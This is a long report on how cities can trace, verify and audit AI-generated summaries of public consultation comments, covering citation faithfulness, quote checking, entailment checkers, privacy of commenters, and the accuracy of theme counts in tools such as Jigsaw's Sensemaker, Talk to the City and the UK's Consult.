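Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, improved the test. Their model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation. They then copy four words of the answer into a passage that the model didn't cite, and run the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

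To find the effect of the planted words, they subtract how often the model cites the passage without them:

effect = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | nothing planted)

Subtracting the rate with nothing planted can completely change how bad a result looks. When the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited it again in 79% to 90% of cases. With nothing planted, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model cited.

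In the main version of the test, the effect was 9% to 15% on questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on questions based on other web pages. Extra training that rewarded correct answers did not help. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. However, they had doctored the passages, so the rate shows how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The models had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

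Public comments often repeat each other's words, so a citation that should point to "Close the street to cars" could easily point to "Don't close the street to cars" instead. Confusing two comments that both complain about vans does no harm, because a reader can check the claim against either one. But the city shouldn't tell a resident "your comment led to this sentence" based on a citation alone.

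### Jigsaw's Sensemaker

A single summary from version 1 of Jigsaw's Sensemaker toolkit can mix traceable and untraceable text. A model proposes topics and subtopics, sorts the statements into them in batches, and describes up to five themes for each subtopic.

The passages on common ground and differences of opinion draw on statements chosen by their votes, and they include citations. A reader who hovers over a citation sees the original statement and its vote counts. This is about as good as a link can be, because the reader can check both what was said and how many people agreed. The minimum of 20 votes is low. If 14 of 20 people agree, the usual 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, even when the voters are a random sample.

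The overview is harder to trace, because it summarises other summaries, including topic summaries that users never see. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports on the toolkit's use in Bowling Green, where nearly 8,000 residents took part and cast over a million votes. Local leaders estimated that the toolkit saved them an average of 28 days of reading. People who use it to save that time are unlikely to go back through the statements to check a sentence in the overview.

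Jigsaw also reports that the software assigns statements to the same topics about 90% of the time when it is run again. A new run may sort some comments differently, so the city has to save the run used for the published report.

### What happens when a model summarises summaries

Suppose three residents write:

- C014: "Vans block the buses every morning."
- C031: "Shut it to cars and let the buses through."
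- C052: "Let the vans in before ten."

The first summary might have one sentence on buses, citing C014 and C031, and another on deliveries, citing C052. A model reads those two sentences and writes, "Residents want reliable buses and morning deliveries." Another model reads that sentence and writes the familiar "Residents support a bus-only street provided morning deliveries are allowed."

If the software passes on only the text, the last sentence has no links, because C052 wasn't in the model's input and the model couldn't cite it. If the software instead copies every identifier upwards, the sentence has three citations and looks well supported, though none of the three residents proposed the bargain. Three irrelevant citations are worse than none because they give the reader a reason to stop checking.

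Errors also build up. If a sentence has a 5% chance of going wrong at each of three steps, and nobody corrects it, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that each sentence rests on only one sentence from the step before, although an overview sentence usually draws on several.

Writing the overview directly from selected comments avoids the problem. When there are too many comments for that, someone should check each overview sentence against the original comments, and the city should publish the intermediate summaries. The pipeline in Cosla's copy of the toolkit makes this fairly easy. It summarises quotes into opinions, opinions into topics and topics into an overview. One output file includes the opinion summaries, but the interactive report uses a shorter file without them.

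### Talk to the City

Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, is built around small claims instead of a long narrative. A model extracts opinions from survey answers or interviews, and the software groups them into topics and subtopics, according to the institute's *Process Card* for the May 2024 version. In the report, a reader can start with a topic, open a claim and see the quotes behind it. In at least one project, on interviews with activists in Michigan, the report linked to the source videos, according to the institute's product overview, *Talk to the City*.

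The institute also tested the tool on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. Reviewers judged about 26 of the 529 extracted claims (4.91%) to be inaccurate or in the wrong place. They removed about 15 of these and corrected the rest. Across the reports so far, up to 10% of the extracted opinions were redundant or filed under the wrong topic.

The model also used words such as "convict," which went against the community's norms. The underlying claim may have been accurate, but the word came from the model. A link to the interview lets a reader discover that.

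Organisers can edit the prompt for every step and choose how aggressively the tool removes duplicates. Both choices affect what people appear to have said. For example, the software might merge "Let the vans in before ten" with "Deliveries should be allowed in the morning," although the first sets a deadline of ten and the second implies midday. The merged claim should keep both quotes, and the record should show the setting that joined them.

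*Finding cruxes in T3C* describes an experimental extension in which a model reads the claims on a topic, writes "crux claims" meant to divide the speakers, and shows who agrees and who disagrees. The speakers never wrote the crux claims, so placing a speaker on the "agree" side is an interpolated position unless that person said as much. The original claims on the same page link to real remarks, so the two kinds of claim need different labels.

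The same approach works for search. Users of *Forage*, a tool from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, ask questions about recorded community conversations and get relevant excerpts and an analysis with citations, so they can compare the analysis with the excerpts.

### Removing a comment to test its influence

Zaghouani proposes a more thorough way to trace a summary, one clause at a time. It has five stages:

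1. Software splits the statement into clauses of roughly 10 to 25 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. A model reads each clause together with each contribution and scores how similar they are.
3. The system removes likely sources and generates the clause again, to see what changes.
4. It looks for places where participants refer to each other directly.
5. It combines the evidence into a confidence score, calibrated against human judgements.

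The system could then show which contributions lie behind a clause and what a given contribution influenced. Zaghouani's example answer lists contributions 47 and 92, with a confidence of 0.78 ± 0.09. Participants could use these links to challenge a clause.

The removal test is the most interesting part. One simple way to score it is to generate the statement several times with a comment and several times without it:

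influence = share of versions with the clause when the comment is in − share when it is out

Suppose a clause about morning deliveries appears in nine of ten versions written from all the comments, and in eight of ten written without C052. The influence of C052 is 0.9 − 0.8, or 0.1, which is small enough to be chance. If the city removes all twelve comments about deliveries, the clause might appear in only one version of ten, for an influence of 0.8. Testing one comment at a time would suggest that none of the twelve mattered, because the other eleven would still support the clause. The city should therefore group comments that make the same point and remove each group as a whole. If a clause still appears often after that, the model probably got it from somewhere else.

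The test can't show that a source supports the clause. Removing either the comments about buses or those about deliveries might make the bargain over the bus-only street disappear from the summary. Both groups would then score as influential, although nobody proposed the bargain. This composite claim could also pass the safety rule Zaghouani suggests, that every clause should have at least one source with confidence above 0.5.

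Zaghouani's estimates for the cost are modest:

| Participants | Fees for models and software | Time for removal tests | Staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $8 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5,000 | $80 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 50,000 | $800 | 18 hours | More than 24 hours |

Removal tests add about 50–60% to the cost of tracing by similarity alone, and repeating each one ten times would cost more. The design is untested, and the figures come from adding up the expected costs of its parts. Zaghouani says that annotation studies still need to set the thresholds. A city could reasonably try the removal test on a few contested sentences before paying for it on every clause.

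### Protecting the people behind the comments

Linking every sentence in a summary to a comment makes the summary easy to check, but it can also reveal which resident wrote the comment. A comment from "the pharmacist on the corner" identifies its author even without a name, and video links reveal a face and a voice. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking frankly, and that others could reuse the same systems to monitor opinions. Mushkani raises the similar concern that someone could use ledgers to track or penalise dissent.

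Replacing names with codes helps, but if all of a person's comments share one code, a reader can assemble a profile of that person. The public version can give each comment a separate identifier, while a restricted table links comments by the same person. Mushkani recommends keeping identity details out of public exports and asking for explicit consent before recording any demographic information.

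Zaghouani proposes levels of consent. A resident might let the city publish their exact words, publish only a paraphrase, or use the comment only in counts. A reader can't check a paraphrase against words the city has withheld, so an independent auditor should see the original and confirm the label. For published totals, Zaghouani suggests differential privacy, which adds small random changes so nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. This suits statistics about who took part, but not the result of a vote on a statement, where people expect the real count.

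Withdrawal is the hardest case because a log that nobody can alter seems incompatible with a resident's request to delete a comment. Mushkani proposes storing sensitive text separately and keeping only a reference and a hash in the log, so that the city can delete the text without breaking the chain. A plain hash doesn't protect short comments, though, because anyone can compute the hash of "Close the street" and look for a match. The city can prevent this by adding a long random secret to the text before hashing it, then deleting the secret along with the comment.

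Good links also make it easier to withdraw a comment, because the record shows which sentences cite it. Staff can then find other support for those sentences, reword them or remove them. They can't recall copies already downloaded, and the city should explain this in the consent form before people comment. The form should also give a date when the city will delete material it no longer needs, late enough for residents and auditors to check the summary first.

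## Checking that contributions support each sentence

A citation tells a reader which comment to look at, but someone still has to check that the comment supports the sentence. The city can do this in five steps:

1. Compare every quotation with the record, character by character.
2. Split the other sentences into single claims.
3. Search the record for comments that could support or contradict each claim.
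4. Test whether those comments entail the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts them has to accept the claim as well.
5. Send doubtful cases to a person.

Software can do most of the first four steps, but it makes far more mistakes with entailment than with quotations.

### How much unsupported content to expect

Newer models still add content their sources don't support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara of how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a text. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so switching to a newer model won't necessarily help.

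Summarising the many texts in a consultation may be harder than summarising one. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by asking for bullet points on a given topic from sets of two to ten documents. Up to 45% of the content was wrong for news articles and up to 75% for conversations. Those models are now old, and the figures count vague or off-topic points as well as inventions. A more useful result for a city is that when none of the documents discussed the topic, GPT-4o still wrote a summary about 44% of the time, despite an instruction to reply that it had found nothing. Before asking for a paragraph on a topic such as wheelchair access, the city should check that at least one participant mentioned it.

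Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They used five datasets, one of which had several documents per summary. Annotators who didn't know which summaries people had written rated the human ones higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but rated GPT and Claude higher for coherence. This makes review harder, because an unsupported sentence can read as smoothly as the rest.

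Correct numbers don't guarantee that a summary's other claims are supported, either. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored model-written summaries of clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 2.73 for handling statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, the lowest of six scores.

Writing from selected evidence seems to make summaries more faithful to their sources. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) built summaries of several news articles from claims already tied to their sources. These summaries scored 0.91 for faithfulness, against 0.85 for a rival method. The scoring models resembled the one that filtered the summaries, which could have inflated the result, but human annotators ranked the systems in the same order. A city can avoid this doubt by checking its summary with a different model from the one that wrote it.

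### Quotations

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested how accurately AI assistants quote the news. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with the quote's accuracy. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini.

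Some quotes were altered versions of real ones. Perplexity changed a Birmingham union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions." The same answer included a quote attributed to the city council that appears to be invented. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky. According to Nieman Lab, an earlier BBC study found that 13% of the quotes that assistants attributed to BBC articles had been changed or weren't in the article.

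These assistants had to find their sources on the web, whereas a city can give its model a fixed set of comments, but a model can still fabricate quotes when it is given the source material. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave Microsoft Copilot five sets of interviews and documents in September 2024 and asked for themes with quotes. On average, 36% of the quotes were exact and 57.5% were fabricated. The researchers checked each quote by searching the data for the whole quote, then for key words and runs of three words.

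The researchers also checked the analyses people had published from the same data. On average, 79% of the quotes in those analyses were exact, and the researchers couldn't find 15% at all. Some of the missing quotes may come from unpublished interviews, since one of the five studies had released only 15 of its 54. Still, a city should run the same check on summaries its staff write.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames Copilot's results on how the researchers used it. They gave it each full dataset at once and asked for every stage of the analysis in a single prompt. De Paoli recommends smaller batches, separate steps and repeated adjustment.

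Results are much better when software checks every quote. In *Interaction-finder* (Chapman and Lassmann, 2026), a model extracted about 200,000 quotes from biology papers, and software found 98% of them in the source. On one topic, it couldn't find 13% of the quotes extracted by GPT-5-nano, 2% of those by GPT-5-mini and 1% of those by GPT-5.

Their software accepts a quote that is at least 80% similar to the source, which allows for changes in formatting. This is too lenient for public comments. Suppose a resident writes "Close the street to cars" and the model quotes "Don't close the street to cars." One common measure of similarity doubles the number of characters the texts share, in order, and divides by their total length. If capitals are ignored, the result is 2 × 24 / (24 + 30), or 0.89, so the quote would pass even though it reverses the resident's meaning.

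The city's software should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation mark style, but otherwise require each quote to match the cited comment exactly. Searching the whole record wouldn't catch quotes credited to the wrong person. If a quote almost matches, an editor can restore the resident's words.

Even a real quote may not support the claim it is cited for. When Chapman and Lassmann checked one extraction from each of 60 topics by hand, the cited passage supported the biological link in 54.

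### Claims and the comments behind them

The rules for splitting sentences are the same as for labelling: one claim at a time, with conditions kept in place. A sentence passes only if every claim in it does. If 1 stands for supported and 0 for unsupported, then:

support(sentence) = min(support(claim₁), …, support(claimₙ))

GauntletScore, a checker that Hobbs and Hinson sell, breaks a text into parts and gives them to several models. In a test on news summaries of several sentences, it caught 33 of the 57 that contained something unsupported. One of its models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. The system got 15 summaries right that this model got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time.

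The next step is to find comments that bear on each claim. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of searching for source sentences. A standard word search found 79% of the right ones and a search by embeddings found 70%, but most of what they returned was irrelevant. Requiring at least two of three methods to find a sentence removed some of the irrelevant ones but still missed about 23% of the right ones. A claim that seems unsupported may therefore have support that the search missed.

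With 200 comments, the city can skip the search and have software check every claim against every comment. For 200 claims, that takes 40,000 short checks. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) describes a similar method, which splits a draft into claims and asks for each source's stance on every claim. Asking for stances also finds comments that contradict a claim, which a search for support can easily miss. The city shouldn't copy the method's last step, which filters out sources that score as unreliable. The scores reward a kind of agreement between sources, so in a consultation this step might exclude a resident for having an unusual opinion.

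Long submissions need more care. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested what happens when software cuts a long document into pieces and checks a claim against each piece separately. The checker marked claims as supported 6% less often, and its answer was most likely to change when the claim's wording came from different parts of the document. The same can happen with separate comments. Neither shopkeeper's comment alone supports the sentence "Two shopkeepers thought they might lose trade", so the checker needs both together.

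### Why a shared topic isn't support

A comment either entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Take "Vans block the buses every morning":

- It entails "Vans hold up the morning buses."
- It contradicts "Vans never get in the way of the buses."
- It does neither for "The city should ban vans from the street."

All three claims share the comment's subject, so they could all score high on similarity to it. A high score helps with finding comments to check, but not with deciding whether they support the claim. The resident may want a ban, a loading bay or later deliveries, and readers can't tell which from the comment.

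*HALT-RAG* (2025) reports that early checkers such as FactCC and SummaC treated the problem as entailment. Today's checkers are either small models trained for the task or general language models that answer a question about the claim and its source.

Both kinds of checker can still accept an unsupported claim because its wording resembles the source. Godbole and Jia measured the share of a claim's neighbouring word pairs that also appear in the source. For example, four of the five pairs in "Don't close the street to cars" also appear in "Close the street to cars", which means the opposite. Where the overlap was greatest, the five checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries. The checkers also tended to reject supported claims that used very different words from the source.

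The question put to the model should also be about the comment itself. If the city asks whether vans block the buses, the model may answer from its training data about streets, so the city should ask whether comment C014 says that they do.

A checker can't always tell whether contributions support a sentence. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) includes a category for sentences that assert nothing a checker could test, such as fragments and rhetorical questions. A person should review these sentences, along with any claim on which two checkers disagree or either has low confidence.

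Agreement between checkers is a good reason to pass a claim, but it happens too rarely to save much work. When two inexpensive models in GauntletScore both rated a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. This settled only 20% of the claims, and the system had to send the rest to a third, more expensive model.

### How accurate the checkers are

Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets that people had labelled. They fixed the system before the test and ran it once, which is reassuring given that they sell it. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

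balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

GauntletScore kept 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones, for a score of 79.5, the same as the best published alternative. A single general-purpose model did about as well on a sample of the claims, keeping 79.7% of the supported ones and catching 79.5% of the unsupported ones. The best checkers still miss about a fifth of unsupported claims, and a city may gain little by combining several models.

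The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. GauntletScore caught 93% of the unsupported claims about Wikipedia citations, but also rejected 29% of the supported ones, some of them over trivial details. On MediaSum, a set of dialogues that is probably a better guide to spoken contributions, it caught only 58% of the unsupported claims. None of the 11 datasets consists of consultation responses.

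Checkers with similar scores can also flag different sentences. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4-turbo, which scored 76.2 on average, with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised model that scored 77.4. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), another specialised checker, MiniCheck, scored higher than GPT-4o on one set of news summaries (78.6 to 71.4) but lower on another (76.7 to 80.2). A city therefore can't assume that a checker that ranks well on a leaderboard will suit public comments.

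Language models used as judges have their own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compared labels from five small and medium-sized models with one person's labels for 492 sentences. The best model's labels differed from the person's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst model's on up to 29%. Models may also score their own writing too highly, so Liu and colleagues left out each model's scores for its own summaries.

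The human labels aren't perfect either. Zhang and colleagues found that people sometimes pass summaries that contain unsupported sentences, so a strict checker can lose points for correctly flagging those sentences.

A judge's score may also measure something other than whether contributions support each sentence. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) trained a judge on human ratings that included how well a summary captures an individual opinion. A summary could capture every resident's opinion and still include a bargain that none of them proposed.

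### Errors peculiar to opinions

Most of these tests use facts, but a summary can misrepresent opinions in other ways. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) scores summaries on whether they preserve opinions "without reversal, dilution, or flattening." A consultation needs a slightly longer list of errors to check for. The comments below are invented.

| Error | Comment | Summary |
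|---|---|---|
| Reversed stance | "Great, another street I can't drive down." | One resident welcomed the closure. |
| Softened objection | "Do not do this. It will ruin us." | One trader urged caution. |
| Invented reason | "Please close the street." | One resident wants the street closed so that children can cross safely. |
| View credited to the wrong group | "Shopkeepers will hate this," from a bus driver | Shopkeepers oppose the closure. |
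| One remark made general | "The bus stop is too dark," from one resident | Participants felt that the bus stop was too dark. |

**Reversed stance.** The city can have software label the stance of the comment and the summary sentence separately, then send any mismatch to a person. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) made this comparison between people's texts and models' versions of them, and excluded from its main analysis the pairs whose stance had flipped. Sarcasm can fool both the labeling software and the summarizing model, so matching labels don't prove that the summary sentence kept the comment's stance.

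An ordinary entailment test can miss a softened objection, as it can any weaker paraphrase, so the test should also run backwards, from the summary sentence to the contribution. If a trader opposes the closure and the summary says "One trader urged caution", the sentence fails because it doesn't entail that the trader opposes the closure. The backwards test should cover only the person's stance and how strongly they hold it, since a summary has to leave out other details.

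An invented reason is easier to catch if the labeller makes it a separate claim, as with the reason about cleaner air in the labelled summary.

**A sentence can attribute a view to the wrong group.** To catch this, the checker needs the contributor's entry in the record as well as the text. A model can also mistake the person running the event for a participant. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* tested three models on interviews and found that 1.2% of the passages the models chose didn't support the theme. Counting passages in which the researcher was speaking raised the figure to 8.6%. At a public meeting, a model could make the same mistake by recording an official's question as a resident's opinion.

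The last error is the simplest to prevent, because software can count the different people behind each claim and flag any plural, such as "participants" or "residents," that rests on only one person. Even when two or three people support a claim, "participants felt" suggests that the view is more widely shared than the comments show, and giving the number would be clearer.

### What the error rates mean for reviewers

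Suppose the city's full report has 200 sentences, and 20 of them are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 180. It therefore flags 34 sentences, 16 unsupported and 18 supported, and misses 4 unsupported ones.

In general, if N is the number of sentences, u the share that are unsupported, c the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of supported sentences that it wrongly flags:

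flagged = N × (u × c + (1 − u) × f)

missed = N × u × (1 − c)

The table replaces the assumed rates for c and f with those that Hobbs and Hinson report, but keeps the 20 unsupported sentences. "Single model" is one of the inexpensive models inside GauntletScore, used alone. The meeting rows use results from MeetingBank, a set of meeting transcripts.

| Rates from | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total to review | Missed |
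|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions above | 16 | 18 | 34 | 4 |
| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 15 | 33 | 48 | 5 |
| Single model, average of 11 datasets | 13 | 20 | 33 | 7 |
| GauntletScore, meetings | 15 | 21 | 36 | 5 |
| Single model, meetings | 13 | 5 | 18 | 7 |

With the assumed rates, a reviewer reads 34 sentences closely instead of 200, and a little over half of the flags are false alarms. A reviewer should therefore check each flagged sentence against the comments, and the system should never delete one automatically. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms teach people to ignore a checker. The share of false alarms rises as summaries improve. If only 4 of the 200 sentences were unsupported, the same checker would flag about 23, and only 3 of those flags would be right.

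The missed sentences are a greater danger, because a reviewer who reads only the flagged ones will never see them. The city could also read a random sample of the 166 sentences that passed. A sample of 40 would contain about one of the four missed sentences on average, but it would have a one in three chance of containing none, so finding no errors in the sample would be weak evidence that the remaining sentences are supported.

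A person should read every sentence that reports agreement, gives a reason or describes an objection, whether or not the checker flagged it, because councillors are most likely to act on those sentences. If the summary is only a page or two, a person should check every sentence.

A second checker can help, depending on how the city combines the two. Suppose both have the assumed rates and make their mistakes independently:

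- If the city reviews any sentence that either one flags, it reviews about 53 and misses about 1.
- If it reviews only those that both flag, it reviews about 15 and misses about 7.

Real checkers miss some of the same errors, so the first option will miss more than this suggests. It is still the better choice for a consultation, where a false claim about what residents want does more harm than an extra half hour of reading.

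None of these rates comes from public comments, and Godbole and Jia advise people to test a checker by hand on their own material before relying on it. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a checker catches 16 of 20 unsupported sentences, the 95% margin of error on that 80% is roughly 17 percentage points either way. The city can create more test cases by adding errors to sentences it knows are supported. It could reverse a stance in some, soften an objection in others, and add a reason or change "one resident" to "participants" in the rest. The share of each type of error that the checker catches will show which sentences people need to read themselves.

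## Checking the counts and who has been left out

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is well supported. Suppose the city's summary reports only a resident's complaint about vans, the number of comments that praise the buses, and the 60 votes for the closure. All three statements would pass the checks for unsupported content. But a councillor who read them wouldn't learn why the other 40 voters didn't back the closure, even if many comments explained it. So the city also has to check the summary's quantities and look for views it left out.

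### What "most" and "many" must rest on

The phrase "most residents" in a model's summary is a claim about numbers, whether or not anything was counted. *REFER* (2025) describes a chain of prompts for catching errors in such claims. One step classifies how frequent each opinion is in the source, another writes the summary, a third compares the two, and a fourth revises the summary to match the source. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* uses a model to score, from zero to ten, how well the prevalence implied by a summary fits the source. A city should get its frequencies by counting labelled contributions, because a model's estimate of how common a view is would itself need checking.

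These are reasonable minimum standards for common wordings:

| Wording | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| "Most" or "a majority" | More than half of a named group, who all answered the same question or from whom the city drew a random sample |
| "Many" | A count, which should replace the word |
| "Some" | At least two people, preferably with the number |
| "Residents want" | The same as "most residents", since a reader could easily take it that way |
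| "Nobody" | A search of every contribution, and then only "no comment mentioned" |
| "Growing concern" | Comparable counts from two dates |

Comments alone are rarely enough to support a claim about what most residents think. If 30 of the 200 commenters complain about vans, most residents aren't necessarily happy with the vans, because the other 170 commenters may have written about something else. To find out how many residents agree, the city has to ask everyone or a random sample.

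It did this with the closure and the deliveries, choosing 100 voters at random from the 200 residents who commented. The 95% margin of error for a share p, when n people vote out of a group of N, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

For the closure, 60% voted in favour, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Between 53% and 67% of the 200 probably support it, so "most of the residents who commented" is a sound estimate. For deliveries, the range is 48% to 62%, so "most" is too strong a claim. Neither vote justifies "most of the city's residents", because the 200 chose to comment and may differ from people who didn't.

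### A share of comments is not a share of people

Suppose ten shopkeepers had each sent five comments about deliveries, and the other 190 residents had each sent one comment about something else. Deliveries would be the subject of 50 of the 240 comments (21%), but only 10 of the 200 people (5%) would have raised them. The gap can be even wider in tools that count statements, such as Jigsaw's, because one long submission may contain dozens.

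The city should count each person once per theme, however often they mention it. Because one person can raise several themes, the theme percentages can add up to more than 100%, and the report should explain this.

Campaign responses need a separate line in the counts, because 40 copies of one letter show less about people's reasons than 40 separate comments. The city can publish each total with and without the campaign responses. The Independent Water Commission's *interim summary of responses* at least names the campaigns whose surveys it considered, one run by Organise and the other by 38 Degrees with Surfers Against Sewage.

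### How well Consult counts themes

Counting people also depends on putting their comments under the right themes. The largest published test of this is *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the team that built Consult, the UK government's tool. It covers Pathways to Work, a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits and employment support. For the test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. The government is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider roll-out in 2027, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

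The evaluation measures agreement with F1, the combination of precision and recall used to score models on TROVE. In its example, Consult gives a response themes A and B, and the reviewer decides on A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes are right, so precision is 1. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 2/3:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

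If Consult and the reviewer agree completely on a second response, that response scores 1, and the average is 0.9. The average excludes responses to which neither assigned a theme.

In the first phase of the review, two people separately reviewed the same 1,000 responses for each question. In the second, one person reviewed each response, up to 5,000 per question. Consult scored 0.816 against the single reviewers, who left its themes unchanged for 73% of responses. Pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other and chose identical themes for 65%. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

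The comparison can't support that conclusion, because reviewers saw Consult's themes first and amended them, which pulls their answers towards Consult's. This can also make Consult agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agree with each other. Suppose two reviewers each leave Consult's themes unchanged on 80% of responses, and choose independently which responses to change. Each matches Consult on 80% of responses, but both leave the themes unchanged on only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). They match each other on those, plus any where they happen to make the same change. This pattern would appear whether Consult were excellent and the reviewers made random mistakes, or Consult were mediocre and each reviewer caught different errors.

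The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. A separate test on responses from a campaign suggests how much the phase can matter:

| Responses | Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main consultation, two reviewers | Reviewer with reviewer | 0.710 |
| Main consultation, one reviewer | Consult with reviewer | 0.816 |
| Campaign, two reviewers | Reviewer with reviewer | About 0.48 |
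| Campaign, two reviewers | Consult with each reviewer | About 0.46 and 0.42 |
| Campaign, one reviewer | Consult with reviewer | About 0.86 |

When people and Consult worked on the same campaign responses in the same phase, Consult did slightly worse than the people. Its score almost doubled in the next phase. Better themes may explain some of that rise, and so may reviewers making fewer changes.

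Reviewers changed 27% of responses in the second phase. They spent a median of 19 seconds on each response and generally longer on longer ones, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that people who check Consult's work usually accept it. To find out whether people would reach the same answers on their own, two people should label a random sample without seeing the software's themes, as the procedure in *When Models Disagree* requires.

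### Errors that change the order of themes

Reviewers in the second phase added 19,047 themes and removed only 6,498, so by their judgment Consult's counts were too low overall. The actual shortfall may be larger, because reviewers can see a wrong theme on the screen but have to think of a missing one themselves.

The Incubator for AI argues that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than exact counts. Across 140 themes, themes moved half a place in the ranking on average, and only four moved more than two places. But this analysis left out any theme that covered less than 5% of the responses to its question, so it can't show whether Consult counts rare views correctly.

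Even a change of one place in the ranking can matter. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, where it had an F1 of 0.76. On one question, Consult put theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After review, B had 329 and A had 250. The researchers describe the effect on rankings as minimal, but a summary based on the original counts would have wrongly named A as the most common theme.

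The reason is that Consult made opposite errors on the two themes. Reviewers removed A from 84 responses and added it to 16, while they removed B from 18 and added it to 70. A city can estimate the effect of such errors by checking a random sample and correcting each theme's count:

corrected count = software's count × precision / recall

For theme A, precision was 234/318 and recall was 234/250. Multiplying the original count of 318 by precision and dividing by recall gives 250, which matches the reviewers' total because they had checked everything. If they had checked only a sample, the corrected figure would be an estimate, and the city should publish the sample size beside it.

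A theme also can't get a count unless it is on the list. In the Scottish test, Consult used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded those people as offering no reason. Some reviewers used "Other" for general negativity or by mistake. But when they returned to these responses, they often found that a theme would have fitted from Consult's original long list that was missing from the shortened one. Keeping the long list lets an auditor see which views lost their own heading.

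In the Pathways to Work review, people used "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, which the Incubator for AI takes as a sign that the list was complete enough. That is still about 3,200 responses. They could be scattered remarks or several small groups that each share a complaint, and the only way to know is to read them.

The evaluation also compared results by disability status, as more consultations should. Reviewers changed 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from people who didn't. "None of the above" rates were almost the same, at 4.41% and 4.39%. The similar error rates are reassuring, but they don't show whether both groups' views get equal attention in the final summary.

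### Mahajan's audit of Canada's AI consultation

Even perfect theme counts don't show whose views reached the summary. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tried to measure this for the consultation on Canada's national AI strategy. The consultation had two parts, a task force of experts and a public call for survey answers or emailed submissions (Scassa, *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*). The government processed the public's answers with several language models and human review. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the department said it had paraphrased some of the output in its report and copied some directly.

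Mahajan compared the published six-sentence summaries on two topics, education and public trust, with the written answers. In an April 2026 preprint, Mahajan reported 5,253 respondents, but this counted 2,392 people twice because they had answered on both topics. A later abstract correctly gives 5,253 records from 2,861 participants.

The audit turns each participant's answers and each summary sentence into an embedding. A participant's coverage score is the similarity between their text and the closest sentence:

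c(i) = max over j of cos(**e**ᵢ, **s**ⱼ)

Here **e**ᵢ is the embedding of participant i's text and **s**ⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. If a resident's comment has similarities of 0.41, 0.72 and 0.55 with three summary sentences, its coverage is 0.72.

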